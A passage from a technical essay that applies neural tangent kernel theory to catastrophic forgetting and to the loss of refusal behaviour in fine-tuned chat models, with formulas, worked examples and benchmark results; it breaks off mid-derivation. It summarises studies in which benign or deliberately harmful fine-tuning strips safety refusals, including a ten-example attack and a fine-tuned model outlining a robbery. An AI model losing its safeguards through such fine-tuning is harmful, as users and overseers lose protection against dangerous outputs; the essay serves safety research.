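# Neural tangent kernel theories of forgetting and the loss of safety behaviour in language model fine-tuning

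## Forgetting, lazy training and the loss of safety behaviour

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on something new damages an ability it already had. For some networks, researchers can use the neural tangent kernel, a tool from deep learning theory, to calculate how the answer to each old input will change, using gradients taken before the new training begins. Theorists developed the tool in 2018 for extremely wide networks that start from random weights, which are very different from commercial language models.

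The calculation would still be useful there. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Customers often fine-tune such a model, which means briefly continuing its training on their own examples. Afterwards, the model may decline fewer harmful requests. This weakening, called safety erosion, can occur even if the examples were harmless.

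### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the original result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar collection, increased the share a little less. A deliberate attack using five passes over ten openly harmful examples raised it to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

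The effect also occurs in newer chat models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight of them on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the runs lasted only 200 steps and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, declines a test request for instructions on robbing a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it starts to lay out a plan for the heist. After fine-tuning on 1,600 school mathematics problems from the dataset GSM8K instead, it still declines.

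That contrast held fairly well across models. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while fine-tuning on GSM8K or a set of medical exam questions mostly changed them by at most a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

Training settings also affect how much safety is lost. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and reduced unsafe replies from about 16% to 4.6% by adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings, while usefulness stayed about the same. Their measure was crude because it counted any reply containing a stock refusal phrase as safe. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmless fine-tuning must always reduce safety this much. The size of the loss depends on the data,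 the model and how the weights move, and a good theory should correctly account for all three.

Qi and colleagues suggested catastrophic forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless as possible causes of the loss of safety behaviour, but tested neither. Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. The unchanged probe still separated the two almost perfectly at the last word of the request in all 138 fine-tuned versions. The models therefore keep this information, at least in a form that a probe can read, and "forgetting" here refers to their loss of the behaviour. The kernel calculation also concerns only behaviour. It describes drift, which is the change in a model's outputs on old inputs after new training, whether for better or worse.

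### How training on one example moves another

A network with weights w maps an input x to an output f(x; w), which we take to be a single number for now. The gradient of this output with respect to the weights measures how strongly each weight affects it. The entries of this gradient are the tangent features of x, written φ(x).

Now train on one new example with input x′ and target y′, using squared error. The gap between the target and the present output, r = y′ − f(x′; w), is the residual. With learning rate η, one gradient step has this effect on the old input x:

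Δw = η r φ(x′)

f(x; w + Δw) ≈ f(x; w) + φ(x) · Δw

change in f(x) ≈ η r K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

The first line is gradient descent, the second is a first-order Taylor expansion, and the third substitutes the first into the second. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced. It is the inner product of the tangent features of two inputs, and it determines how much learning on one input changes the model's output on the other.

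A network with two weights illustrates how training on a new input changes the output for an old one. If the tangent features are (2, 1) for the old input and (1, 1) for the new one, the kernel is 3, and a gradient step on the new input with learning rate 0.01 and residual 1 raises the old output by 0.03. If the new input has tangent features (1, −2) instead, the kernel is zero and the old output does not change to first order, however large the residual on the new input.

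A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, so K(x, x′) becomes a matrix. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the residual is a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, minus the model's predicted probabilities. A correct token that the model already predicts with 99% confidence therefore has almost no effect on the update. Under LoRA, the tangent features are gradients with respect to the trainable weights only. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the kernel must be rescaled too.

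The three lines cover one small step. To get through a whole training run, the simplest course is to pretend that the tangent features never change. That gives the linearised model, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its starting weights w₀:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

This model is linear in the weights, but it can be a very complicated function of x because the tangent features are. Its kernel K₀ is fixed, and anyone with the starting network can compute it. The kernel of an actual finite network at its current weights is called an empirical NTK. For fine-tuning, the relevant weights are usually those at the start.

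With a fixed kernel and squared error, Jacot and colleagues could solve the training equation outright. Let X stand for all the new training inputs and r₀ for their residuals at the start. After training for time t, in the limit of very small steps, the old input has moved by

drift on x = K₀(x, X) K₀(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−t K₀(X, X))) r₀

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The residuals at the start of training are r₀. The bracket gives the part of them that the network has fitted by time t, which grows fastest along the directions in which the kernel is largest. The inverse corrects for similar training examples, which would otherwise be counted twice. K₀(x, X) then gives the resulting change in the network's output on the old input x. Every term can be computed before the first training step.

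### Why the kernel can stay constant

In a real network the tangent features depend on the weights, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers widen, the initial kernel approaches a fixed function that does not depend on the random draw of weights, and that in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays constant throughout training. Their theorems cover fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, random Gaussian starting weights and a factor of 1/√n on each layer of n neurons.

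One hidden layer shows why. Take

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ σ(bᵢ · x)

with n neurons, activation function σ and weights aᵢ and bᵢ. Each weight has a gradient of size about 1/√n, so training moves each weight by about that much. The effect of each move on the output is smaller again by 1/√n, which makes it 1/n, and n such effects add up to a change of ordinary size. The kernel, meanwhile, is an average over the n neurons. Each term in the average has shifted by only about 1/√n, or 1% for ten thousand neurons, and so the average has hardly shifted either. The output can go wherever the training data push it while the kernel stays almost where it was.

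Great width is one way to get this behaviour, and there are others. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, defined lazy training as the case in which a network and its linearised model stay close until training stops. (Any network stays close to its linearisation for the first few steps.) For squared error they derived a sufficient condition, which is that the following number be much smaller than 1:

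κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ × ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖²

The first factor is the distance from the starting outputs to the targets. D²f measures how quickly the tangent features change as the weights move, and Df measures how large they are. Multiplying the network's output by a constant α multiplies both derivatives by α, but the one in the denominator is squared, so κ shrinks like 1/α as long as the starting outputs stay bounded. With a large multiplier, the weights need to move so little to reach the targets that the tangent features barely change. Chizat and colleagues proved that, for networks of any fixed width that start with an output of zero, the weights travel a distance of order 1/α over a fixed training time, and the outputs differ from those of the linearised model by the same order.

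The criterion gives some reason to expect that fine-tuning is lazier than training from scratch. A chat model already does passably on most instruction data, so the distance to the targets starts small. The runs are also short, and the bound that Chizat and colleagues give for squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. But this argument only makes lazier training plausible, because the other two factors could take almost any value in a network with billions of weights. Researchers still have to measure how far the kernel moves.

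### When features change

Feature learning is training that substantially changes the tangent features and internal representations, so that the initial kernel no longer predicts training well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review written for physicists, explains that which regime a very wide network falls into depends on how its starting weights, learning rate and width scale together. When features change, the kernel tends to align with the function the network is learning, which can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs.

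Feature learning seems to account for much of what makes neural networks useful. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, once normally and once in a linearised form. The normal VGG-11 network classified 89.7% of the test images correctly and the linearised one 61.7%. For a ResNet the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. The linearised networks did no better on their training images than on the test images, so part of the gap is a failure to fit the data. All of these networks also started from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned its features before fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against lazy training as an explanation of how networks become good in the first place, but much weaker evidence about what happens in two hundred further steps of fine-tuning.

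One can calculate drift in advance under lazy training, where the kernel stays fixed, but generally not under feature learning. The three-line derivation holds at every instant in both regimes if one uses the kernel at that instant. Under feature learning, however, one would have to add up the effects of a changing kernel, and the only general way to find out how it changes is to run the training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the moving kernel "hopeless to work with" for this reason. Two inputs with no overlap at the start can also gain some during training, which one can't predict from the initial kernel.

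"Lazy" may be a poor name for the fixed-kernel case. Jacot and colleagues had already noted that each hidden neuron changes less as the width grows, while the neurons together change enough for the lower layers to learn. In *Understanding the Role of Depth in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) trained a very wide network on text and found that its last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 neurons and 10.6 at 30,000, although no single neuron moved much. They conclude that features can be said to evolve even in this regime. Their results fit the theory only loosely, since the largest single shift should shrink with width but rose from 0.10 to 0.14. Their argument also does not contradict the theorem, because a layer can move in total while the kernel stays constant.

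A collapse in refusals is not, on its own, evidence that a model has left the lazy regime. Lazy training does not limit how far the outputs move, and a linearised model with an invertible kernel matrix can fit its new training data perfectly.

### What the kernel would have to predict

To apply this calculation to refusal, we can take the output f(x) to be the refusal margin, which is the model's log-probability of starting a refusal minus its log-probability of starting to comply. If fine-tuning is lazy, the starting weights, the new dataset and the training settings together determine how the margin of every harmful request will drift, and we can compute that drift from gradients taken before training. Cross-entropy loss has no closed formula like the one above, so we train the linearised model numerically instead, which still requires only the initial tangent features from the network.

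To match Cao and colleagues' results, the computed drift should lower margins substantially for Alpaca on Llama-3.1-8B and barely change them for GSM8K. It should also identify OLMo-2-13B as the model in which GSM8K does harm. A complete account would also explain why runs that differed only in their random seed differed by up to 26 points in harmful compliance. Correctly ranking Alpaca as more harmful than GSM8K on most models would not be very impressive, since the rule of thumb that general instruction data are worse than narrow task data gives the same ranking.

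If features change during fine-tuning, no theorem guarantees that predictions from the initial kernel will hold. The kernel might still rank datasets correctly or predict the direction of the drift. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) similarly uses the kernel to interpret networks outside the lazy regime, without such a guarantee.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on as few as 100 harmless examples, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They then selected examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety, but high-conflict, low-conflict and random selections all did comparable damage. On a simple kernel account, the selection should have mattered, because the inner product of gradients determines how training on one input affects the output on another.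 The result is weaker evidence against the kernel account if the conflict score doesn't closely track the kernel between the training examples and the harmful requests, or if any 100 examples are enough to push most refusal margins below zero.

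## How the kernel overlap matrix predicts forgetting

The drift formula covers one old input at a time, but fine-tuning can affect many of a chat model's behaviours and may use thousands of examples. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the formula for whole datasets and splits it into factors. One factor is the kernel overlap matrix, which contains the cosines between the principal tangent directions of an old task and those of a new one. The paper concludes that forgetting gets worse as two tasks become more aligned. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but this conclusion is too simple, because training on one of two aligned tasks can leave the other intact if their data agree.

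This work belongs to continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks without revisiting the data from earlier ones. Fine-tuning a chat model is a case with two tasks, the developer's safety training followed by training on the customer's examples.

### One regression after another

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, had already solved the fixed-kernel equations for a series of tasks. Suppose a network has learned k − 1 tasks, and its residuals on the training inputs X_k of the next task are r_k. After it has finished training on task k, its output on any input x is

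f_k(x) = f_(k−1)(x) + K(x, X_k) (K(X_k, X_k) + λI)⁻¹ r_k

The last term is the drift formula for squared error after unlimited training time, with the addition of λ, which sets the strength of a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their values at the end of the previous task. Doan and colleagues call this penalty weight decay, although ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.

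This equation has the form of kernel ridge regression. Each task adds one such regression, fitted to the residuals, which are the previous model's errors on the new data. If the residuals are all zero, no output changes anywhere. The equation uses the same kernel K for every task, which is a strong assumption when there are many tasks.

### The factors of forgetting

Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared length of the drift. For an old task S and a new task T, this is

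forgetting = ‖δ‖² = Σ (f_T(x) − f_S(x))²

where the sum runs over the old task's test inputs. Let the matrix Φ_S have the tangent features of these inputs as its rows, and let Φ_T do the same for the new training inputs. In the linearised model,

δ = Φ_S (w_T − w_S)

w_T − w_S = Φ_Tᵀ (Φ_T Φ_Tᵀ + λI)⁻¹ r

The next step is a singular value decomposition, Φ_S = U_S Σ_S V_Sᵀ. The columns of V_S are the principal tangent directions of the old task, which are perpendicular directions of unit length in weight space. The singular values on the diagonal of Σ_S measure how strongly the old outputs respond when the weights move along each direction. U_S describes how that response divides among the old inputs. Decomposing Φ_T in the same way and substituting gives

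δ = U_S Σ_S (V_Sᵀ V_T) M r, where M = Σ_T (Σ_T² + λI)⁻¹ U_Tᵀ

The expression is again easiest to read from right to left. M converts the residuals r into the distance the weights move along each of the new task's principal directions. The overlap matrix V_Sᵀ V_T converts those distances into movement along the old task's principal directions, and Σ_S multiplies the movement along each direction by the old outputs' sensitivity to it. U_S spreads the result over the individual inputs without changing its length.

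Along a direction where the new data have singular value σ, the factor M multiplies the residual by σ/(σ² + λ). With no penalty (λ = 0), this multiplier is 1/σ, so for a given residual the weights must move furthest along directions that barely affect the new outputs. A positive λ caps the multiplier at 1/(2√λ) but leaves some of the new data unlearned.

If several tasks follow the old one, their drifts add up before the squaring:

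forgetting = ‖ Σ_k U_S Σ_S (V_Sᵀ V_k) M_k r_k ‖²

This is Theorem 1 of Doan and colleagues. Because the sum is inside the norm, a later task can undo the drift that an earlier one caused.

### An example with two vectors

Suppose one old input has tangent features (2, 0) and one new input has (cos a, sin a), where a is the angle between them. Let the residual on the new input be 1 and λ be zero. The shortest weight change that fits the new input is (cos a, sin a). It changes the old output by 2 cos a, so forgetting is 4 cos² a, which is 4 at 0 degrees, 1 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. In terms of the theorem, the old singular value is 2, the overlap matrix is the number cos a, and M and the residual are both 1. Setting λ to 1 would halve M and cut forgetting to a quarter, but the new output would move only halfway to its target.

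Now reverse the order, so that (cos a, sin a) belongs to the old input and the network trains on (2, 0) with a residual of 1. The weights need to move by only (0.5, 0), because this output changes by 2 for every unit of movement. The old output changes by 0.5 cos a and forgetting is 0.25 cos² a, one sixteenth of what it was. For any two single inputs without a penalty,

drift = r × (‖φ_old‖ / ‖φ_new‖) × cos a

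Forgetting depends on which task is trained first, even though the angle between the two tasks is the same in either order. It is greater when the old behaviour has long tangent features, because its outputs change more for a given weight change, and when the new data has short ones, because fitting it requires larger weight changes. This asymmetry arises because the network trains on each task until it fits the data. A single gradient step would change the other task's output by 2 cos a times the learning rate in either order, since the kernel is symmetric.

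The example also shows that drift differs from harm. At 60 degrees the old output rises by 1, which makes it wrong by 1 if it was correct before, but corrects it if it was too low by 1. Forgetting equals 1 in both cases because the formula does not include the old task's correct answers. For the same reason, a fine-tuning run that raises every refusal margin by two units gets the same forgetting score as one that lowers every margin by two. Predicting safety erosion requires keeping the sign of δ and checking whether the change takes the margin below zero.

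### The angle bound

Doan and colleagues also derived a simpler upper bound from their theorem. It uses principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest one between any direction in the span of the old tangent features and any direction in the span of the new ones. The next is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Their cosines are the singular values of the overlap matrix. Since the length of M r is the distance that the weights travel, the bound for two tasks says that

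forgetting ≤ (largest old singular value)² × (largest cosine)² × (distance travelled)²

In the two-vector example, the two sides of the bound are equal. With more data, the bound can be far too high because it treats all movement as if it were along the most aligned and most sensitive direction. It is also only an upper bound on forgetting, so it can't show that any damage must occur. Showing that requires a lower bound based on tangent-space overlap.

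For more than two tasks, the published bound is wrong because it adds up the squared drifts of the later tasks, and this sum can be less than the square of the total drift. Suppose the new input lies at angle zero, and a third task then raises its target by another 1. The old output rises by 2 each time, so the total drift is 4 and forgetting is 16, but the published bound allows only 8. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives a general inequality that corrects the bound by multiplying the sum by the number of later tasks. If the third task had instead returned the target to its starting value, the two drifts would have cancelled and forgetting would have been zero.

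### Aligned tasks that agree

In the example, forgetting is worst at angle zero, where any change in the new output changes the old output by twice as much. With a residual of 1, no setting of the weights can fit both the old and new data at that angle. The example assumes a residual of 1 at every angle, so the conflict between the old and new data grows as the angle shrinks.

Evron and colleagues removed that conflict by assuming that one set of weights fits every task. They studied linear regression, whose results carry over to networks with a fixed kernel. In the example, let the correct weights be (u, 1) for any number u. Starting from zero, the network learns (u, 0) from the old input. Its residual on the new input is then sin a instead of 1, and forgetting becomes 4 cos² a sin² a. This is zero at 0 degrees, rises to 1 at 45 degrees and returns to zero at 90.

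The same pattern holds in general. A network trained once on each of two tasks forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. Intermediate angles cause the most forgetting. If training alternates between the tasks, the worst angle becomes smaller, because each round reduces forgetting more slowly when the angle is small. After ten rounds, the worst angle is in theory about 13 degrees. Several studies of neural networks have also found the most interference at intermediate similarity, according to the literature review in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026).

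Evron and colleagues also gave a case in which the angle bound is uninformative. The old task has one input, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the new task has that same input plus (0, 1, 0, 0). The largest cosine is 1, so the bound permits substantial forgetting, but none occurs because the new data include the old example with the same label. Theorem 1 correctly predicts this. The residual on the shared input is zero, so the weights move only along the second direction, which doesn't affect the old output. The two papers agree on the exact formula for two tasks and disagree only about what the looser bound suggests.

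When a chat model trains on harmless instructions, one set of weights can probably fit both those instructions and the earlier safety training, since nothing in a cooking recipe requires the model to help with a robbery. Forgetting would then be a side effect of which solution training reaches. The same can't be assumed for the ten openly harmful examples in the attack by Qi and colleagues, which train the model to do the opposite of what safety training taught. On this account, high overlap would make the attack more effective but could be harmless for ordinary data.

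Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separated overlap from conflict more directly. Their theory covers very wide networks, and its simplest version trains only the output layer on fixed random features. They measure how similar two tasks are in three ways. Feature overlap is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the tasks' features. Relevant-feature similarity counts only the features on which the tasks' answers depend. Rule similarity compares the answers themselves within the shared features. The squared error on the first task after learning the second, relative to the size of the labels, is then

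forgetting = 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

If the second task repeats the first one's images and labels, both similarities are 1 and forgetting is zero. If it repeats the images with opposite labels, rule similarity is −1 and forgetting is 4, because every output is wrong by twice its label. Feature overlap is complete in both cases. Shan and colleagues built pairs of tasks from photographs with random labels, varying how many photographs the tasks shared and how many of the labels they flipped. Forgetting closely followed the formula and did not depend on feature overlap.

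Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, examined how the residual affects forgetting. They trained a small network on one group of handwritten digits and then on another, and recorded the drift in 500 outputs on the first group. Four directions in output space held 90% of the squared drift. When they put a random residual of the same length through the same kernels, it took 217 directions to reach 90%. The overlap between the tasks limits which drifts are possible, but the residual strongly influences which of them occurs.

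### Projecting the overlap away

If forgetting depends on the overlap matrix, one remedy is to remove the overlapping part of each update. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, before the kernel theory of forgetting existed. Their method, OGD, stores tangent features from old examples and, during new training, subtracts from each gradient the part that lies in the span of those features. Researchers have since tried similar projections to protect refusals in language models.

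Let P be the matrix that carries out this subtraction. Doan and colleagues showed that OGD replaces the overlap matrix V_Sᵀ V_T with V_Sᵀ P V_T, and M changes too because the network must now fit the new data using only the permitted directions. In the two-vector example, P removes the first coordinate, so the weights move by (0, 1/sin a) and the old output does not change. This move has length 1.15 at 60 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees, and at 0 degrees no permitted move fits the new input. Projection therefore requires the longest moves where the tasks overlap most, and longer moves make the tangent features less likely to stay fixed.

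Bennani and colleagues proved that, with a fixed kernel, OGD leaves the output on every stored example exactly unchanged through any number of later tasks. The guarantee doesn't extend to old inputs whose tangent features lie partly outside the span of the stored features. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) points out that storing every gradient isn't feasible for deep networks in general. For a model with 7 billion trainable weights, a single gradient at two bytes per number takes up 14 gigabytes.

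GEM (gradient episodic memory) stores old examples instead of their tangent features. It computes the gradient of the average loss on each old task and projects the update only if it would increase one of those losses. Doan and colleagues analysed a variant that always projects, called GEM-NT for "no transfer". Under squared error, the gradient of the loss on an example is its tangent features multiplied by its residual. The examples the network has learned worst therefore dominate the average, and an example it has learned perfectly contributes nothing. If the old input in the two-vector example has zero error, GEM-NT has no direction to project against, and forgetting is 4 cos² a as before. Doan and colleagues consider this counterintuitive, because GEM-NT gives the least protection to the examples the network has learned best.

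Doan and colleagues' method, PCA-OGD, makes better use of limited memory. OGD stores the tangent features of d randomly chosen examples, while PCA-OGD takes a larger sample and stores its d leading principal directions. This replaces the largest old singular value in the upper bound with the one in position d + 1. The gain is large if the singular values fall quickly and small if they are nearly equal. In a regression problem they designed to have nearly equal singular values, 25 directions captured only 26% of the variance. OGD forgot almost nothing on this problem, while PCA-OGD's error on old tasks varied drastically.

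### Experiments on digits and photographs

Doan and colleagues tested these methods on small image classifiers trained from random weights. Three of their benchmarks use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST and Rotated MNIST have 15 tasks each. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels differently for each task, and Rotated MNIST turns the digits a further 5 degrees each time. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs. The fourth benchmark, Split CIFAR, divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks. The table shows how far accuracy on earlier tasks fell from its peak, on average, in percentage points.

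| Benchmark | Plain training | EWC | A-GEM | OGD | PCA-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 14.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 29.6 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| Split MNIST | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Split CIFAR | 22.7 | 6.6 | 31.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The table doesn't test GEM-NT because the experiments used A-GEM, a faster relative of GEM, in its place. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, rather than using projection.

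PCA-OGD forgot less than OGD on all four benchmarks, and the differences mostly match the theory. On Rotated MNIST, 100 principal directions capture 86% of the variance in the tangent features, and PCA-OGD performed about as well as OGD with twice the memory. On Permuted MNIST, 100 directions capture only 62%, and PCA-OGD and OGD performed almost equally well. However, EWC forgot least on Permuted MNIST, and A-GEM forgot least on Rotated MNIST.

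Doan and colleagues tested the overlap matrix directly on Rotated MNIST. They compared the loss of accuracy on the first task with the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix between the first and fifteenth tasks. Smaller eigenvalues went with smaller losses, and PCA-OGD lost 7% to 10% less accuracy than OGD. This suggests that reducing overlap reduces forgetting, but because the two tasks were the same throughout, it doesn't establish that overlap can rank different pairs of tasks by how much they interfere.

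Their other results are mixed on that. Neighbouring tasks overlap much less on Permuted MNIST than on Rotated MNIST, and plain training forgot only half as much on Permuted MNIST, as the overlap account predicts. Within Rotated MNIST, however, the network forgot least on the tasks most similar to the last one. After the last task, the plainly trained network still classified 93% of the digits correctly at the previous rotation, 5 degrees away, but only 26% at the first, 70 degrees away. Part of this gap is due to age, since 14 tasks followed the first. On Permuted MNIST, where all tasks are equally alike, accuracy on the first task also fell, though only to 57%. The residual probably explains much of the rest of the gap, because a digit turned by 5 degrees keeps its label, so a network that already recognises it has little left to learn.

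Hidekel and Raviv did compare different pairs of tasks, measuring the size of the kernel between the old and new inputs before training for all ten pairs in Split MNIST. This predicted forgetting well, with a rank correlation of 0.88. On a similar benchmark made from CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation was only 0.36, which they attribute to larger changes in the kernel. These tasks all share one output layer and each introduces new classes, so the conflict may be similar from pair to pair, in which case overlap would account for most of the variation in forgetting. The conflict may vary more across a fine-tuning customer's datasets.

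### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes squared error, training to convergence and the same kernel for every task. Language model fine-tuning doesn't meet the first two assumptions, and whether it meets the third has to be measured.

Replacing squared error with cross-entropy does less damage than one might expect. In the linearised model, every step of plain gradient descent is still a weighted sum of the new tangent features. The total weight change must therefore lie in their span, and the drift keeps the form

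δ = U_S Σ_S (V_Sᵀ V_T) c

The vector c, obtained by training the linearised model numerically, replaces M r. If the overlap matrix is zero, the drift is still zero. With an optimiser such as Adam, this holds only for the rescaled tangent features.

Stopping early changes how far the weights move along each direction. After training for time t without a penalty, the multiplier along a direction with singular value σ is (1 − e^(−tσ²))/σ. For long training this approaches 1/σ, so a given residual moves the weights furthest along the directions that affect the new outputs least. For short training it is roughly tσ, so the same residual moves them furthest along the directions that affect those outputs most. A ranking of datasets by the forgetting they would cause at convergence could therefore be wrong for runs as short as those of Cao and colleagues, even if the kernel stayed constant.

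Bennani and colleagues estimated how much changes in the kernel matter by comparing OGD with OGD+, a version that recalculates the stored tangent features at the end of each task. Recalculating cut average forgetting from 17.8 to 8.6 points on Rotated MNIST and from 9.7 to 6.0 on Permuted MNIST, so out-of-date tangent features seem to have caused a large part of the forgetting in those tests. The networks in both tests had about two weights per training example. Recalculating made no clear difference on Split CIFAR, with 28 weights per example, or on a set of bird photographs, with 1,166.

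The bird experiment is the closest of these to fine-tuning. Bennani and colleagues froze the image-processing layers of a pretrained network and trained a small classifier on top. OGD still lost 13 points. Recalculation didn't help, so outdated features are probably not the main cause. Limited memory is one possible explanation, since the theorem's guarantee covers only the stored examples.

Hidekel and Raviv tested the formula's predictions of the drift itself. They froze pretrained image networks and trained only a linear output layer on each with squared error, which made the models exactly linear in their trainable weights. The cosine between the predicted and actual drifts was 0.994 for one network and above 0.9999 for two others. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the cosine stayed above 0.99 for a single change of task. The kernel moved more over a longer series, and after four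 further tasks the main directions of the old kernel had turned by an average of 26 degrees on MNIST and 34 on CIFAR-10.

For the theory to apply to a single fine-tuning run, the tangent features have to stay nearly fixed only during that run, rather than through 15 or 20 tasks as in these benchmarks. But fine-tuning usually changes weights deep inside the network, with or without LoRA, so the formula is only an approximation. Its accuracy on small image classifiers is weak evidence of how large the error would be in a language model.

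## Why small weight changes can still alter unrelated behaviour

Developers can try to protect old behaviour by lowering the learning rate, stopping early or penalising distance from the starting weights, but even small weight changes can alter that behaviour. The angle bound sets an upper limit on forgetting that grows with the square of the distance the weights move. That limit also depends on how strongly the old outputs respond to each unit of movement, so it can be high even when the weights move little. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound. Under certain conditions, gradient descent that fits a few new examples must change outputs elsewhere by at least a certain amount, even if the weights barely move.

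### The same side effect from a tenth of the movement

Suppose a network has two weights. A training example has tangent features (1, 0) and a residual of 1, and an unrelated input has tangent features (0.5, 0). Gradient descent fits the example by adding (1, 0) to the weights, which also raises the output on the unrelated input by 0.5.

If we multiply both sets of tangent features by ten, the weights need to move only a tenth as far, by (0.1, 0), to fit the example. But the unrelated output now has a gradient of (5, 0), so it still rises by 0.5, as much as before.

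For any number of examples, multiplying every kernel entry by a constant doesn't change the drift after long training, because the drift formula then contains the kernel once and its inverse once. The output multiplier that Chizat and colleagues used to make networks lazy rescales the kernel in this way.

### Spillover and tangent-space overlap

Awasthi and colleagues use "spillover" for unanticipated changes that a local round of fine-tuning causes elsewhere. They measure it on an evaluation population, which can be any distribution of inputs, such as harmful requests:

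spillover = ½ E ‖f(x; ŵ) − f(x; w₀)‖²

ŵ denotes the fine-tuned weights and E the average over the population. Spillover is therefore half the mean squared drift. Like the forgetting score, it counts improvements and damage alike.

The population tangent kernel shows how sensitive these outputs are to the weights. For a single output, it is

K_eval = E[φ(x) φ(x)ᵀ]

The matrix K_eval has a row and a column for each weight, whereas the ordinary NTK compares inputs. If the weights change by a small vector Δ, the mean squared change in the population's outputs is approximately Δᵀ K_eval Δ.

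Gradient descent can't use every direction in weight space equally, so the theorem needs to know how sensitive the population is along the directions that fine-tuning uses. Tangent-space overlap, written γ, is the least sensitivity of the evaluation population to a unit weight change within the span of the fine-tuning examples' tangent features:

γ² = minimum of vᵀ K_eval v, over all v of length 1 in that span

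In the example, γ is 0.5 before the multiplication and 5 after it. Unlike the entries of the overlap matrix that Doan and colleagues used, γ is not a cosine. It is meaningful only relative to σ_max, the most that a unit weight change can alter the fine-tuning outputs. σ_max is 1 before the multiplication and 10 after it, so the ratio γ/σ_max is 0.5 both times.

### The lower bound

The argument is short for a linearised model. Let r be the vector of residuals on the fine-tuning examples. A unit weight change alters those outputs by at most σ_max, so fitting the examples requires a movement of at least ‖r‖/σ_max. Under gradient descent, the whole movement lies in the span of the examples' tangent features. Within that span, a movement of length ‖Δ‖ causes spillover of at least ½γ²‖Δ‖². Therefore

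spillover ≥ ½ (γ‖r‖ / σ_max)²

In both versions of the example, the minimum spillover is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, which is exactly the spillover that occurs. The paper's derivation drops the factor of one half and would give a minimum of 0.25, which is false here. This error doesn't affect the main theorem, because the theorem's constant is unspecified.

In a real network, the tangent features change as the weights move, so the weights can leave the original span and the outputs no longer follow the linear approximation exactly. Theorem 7 of Awasthi and colleagues shows that a lower bound still holds if these deviations are small enough. The theorem assumes that training uses squared error and plain gradient descent with small steps, and that it converges. It also assumes that the examples' tangent features are linearly independent, so σ_min, the smallest singular value of their matrix Φ, is above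 zero.

The smoothness assumption applies within some ball around the starting weights. Moving the weights by a distance s may change Φ by at most β_S s, and may change the evaluation population's tangent features by at most βs on a root-mean-square average. With Λ² as the largest eigenvalue of K_eval, the residuals must also satisfy

‖r‖ ≤ c γ × min{ σ_min⁴ / (Λ β_S σ_max²), σ_min⁴ / (β σ_max³) }

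A further limit on ‖r‖, which doesn't involve γ, keeps the weights inside the ball. The conclusion is then

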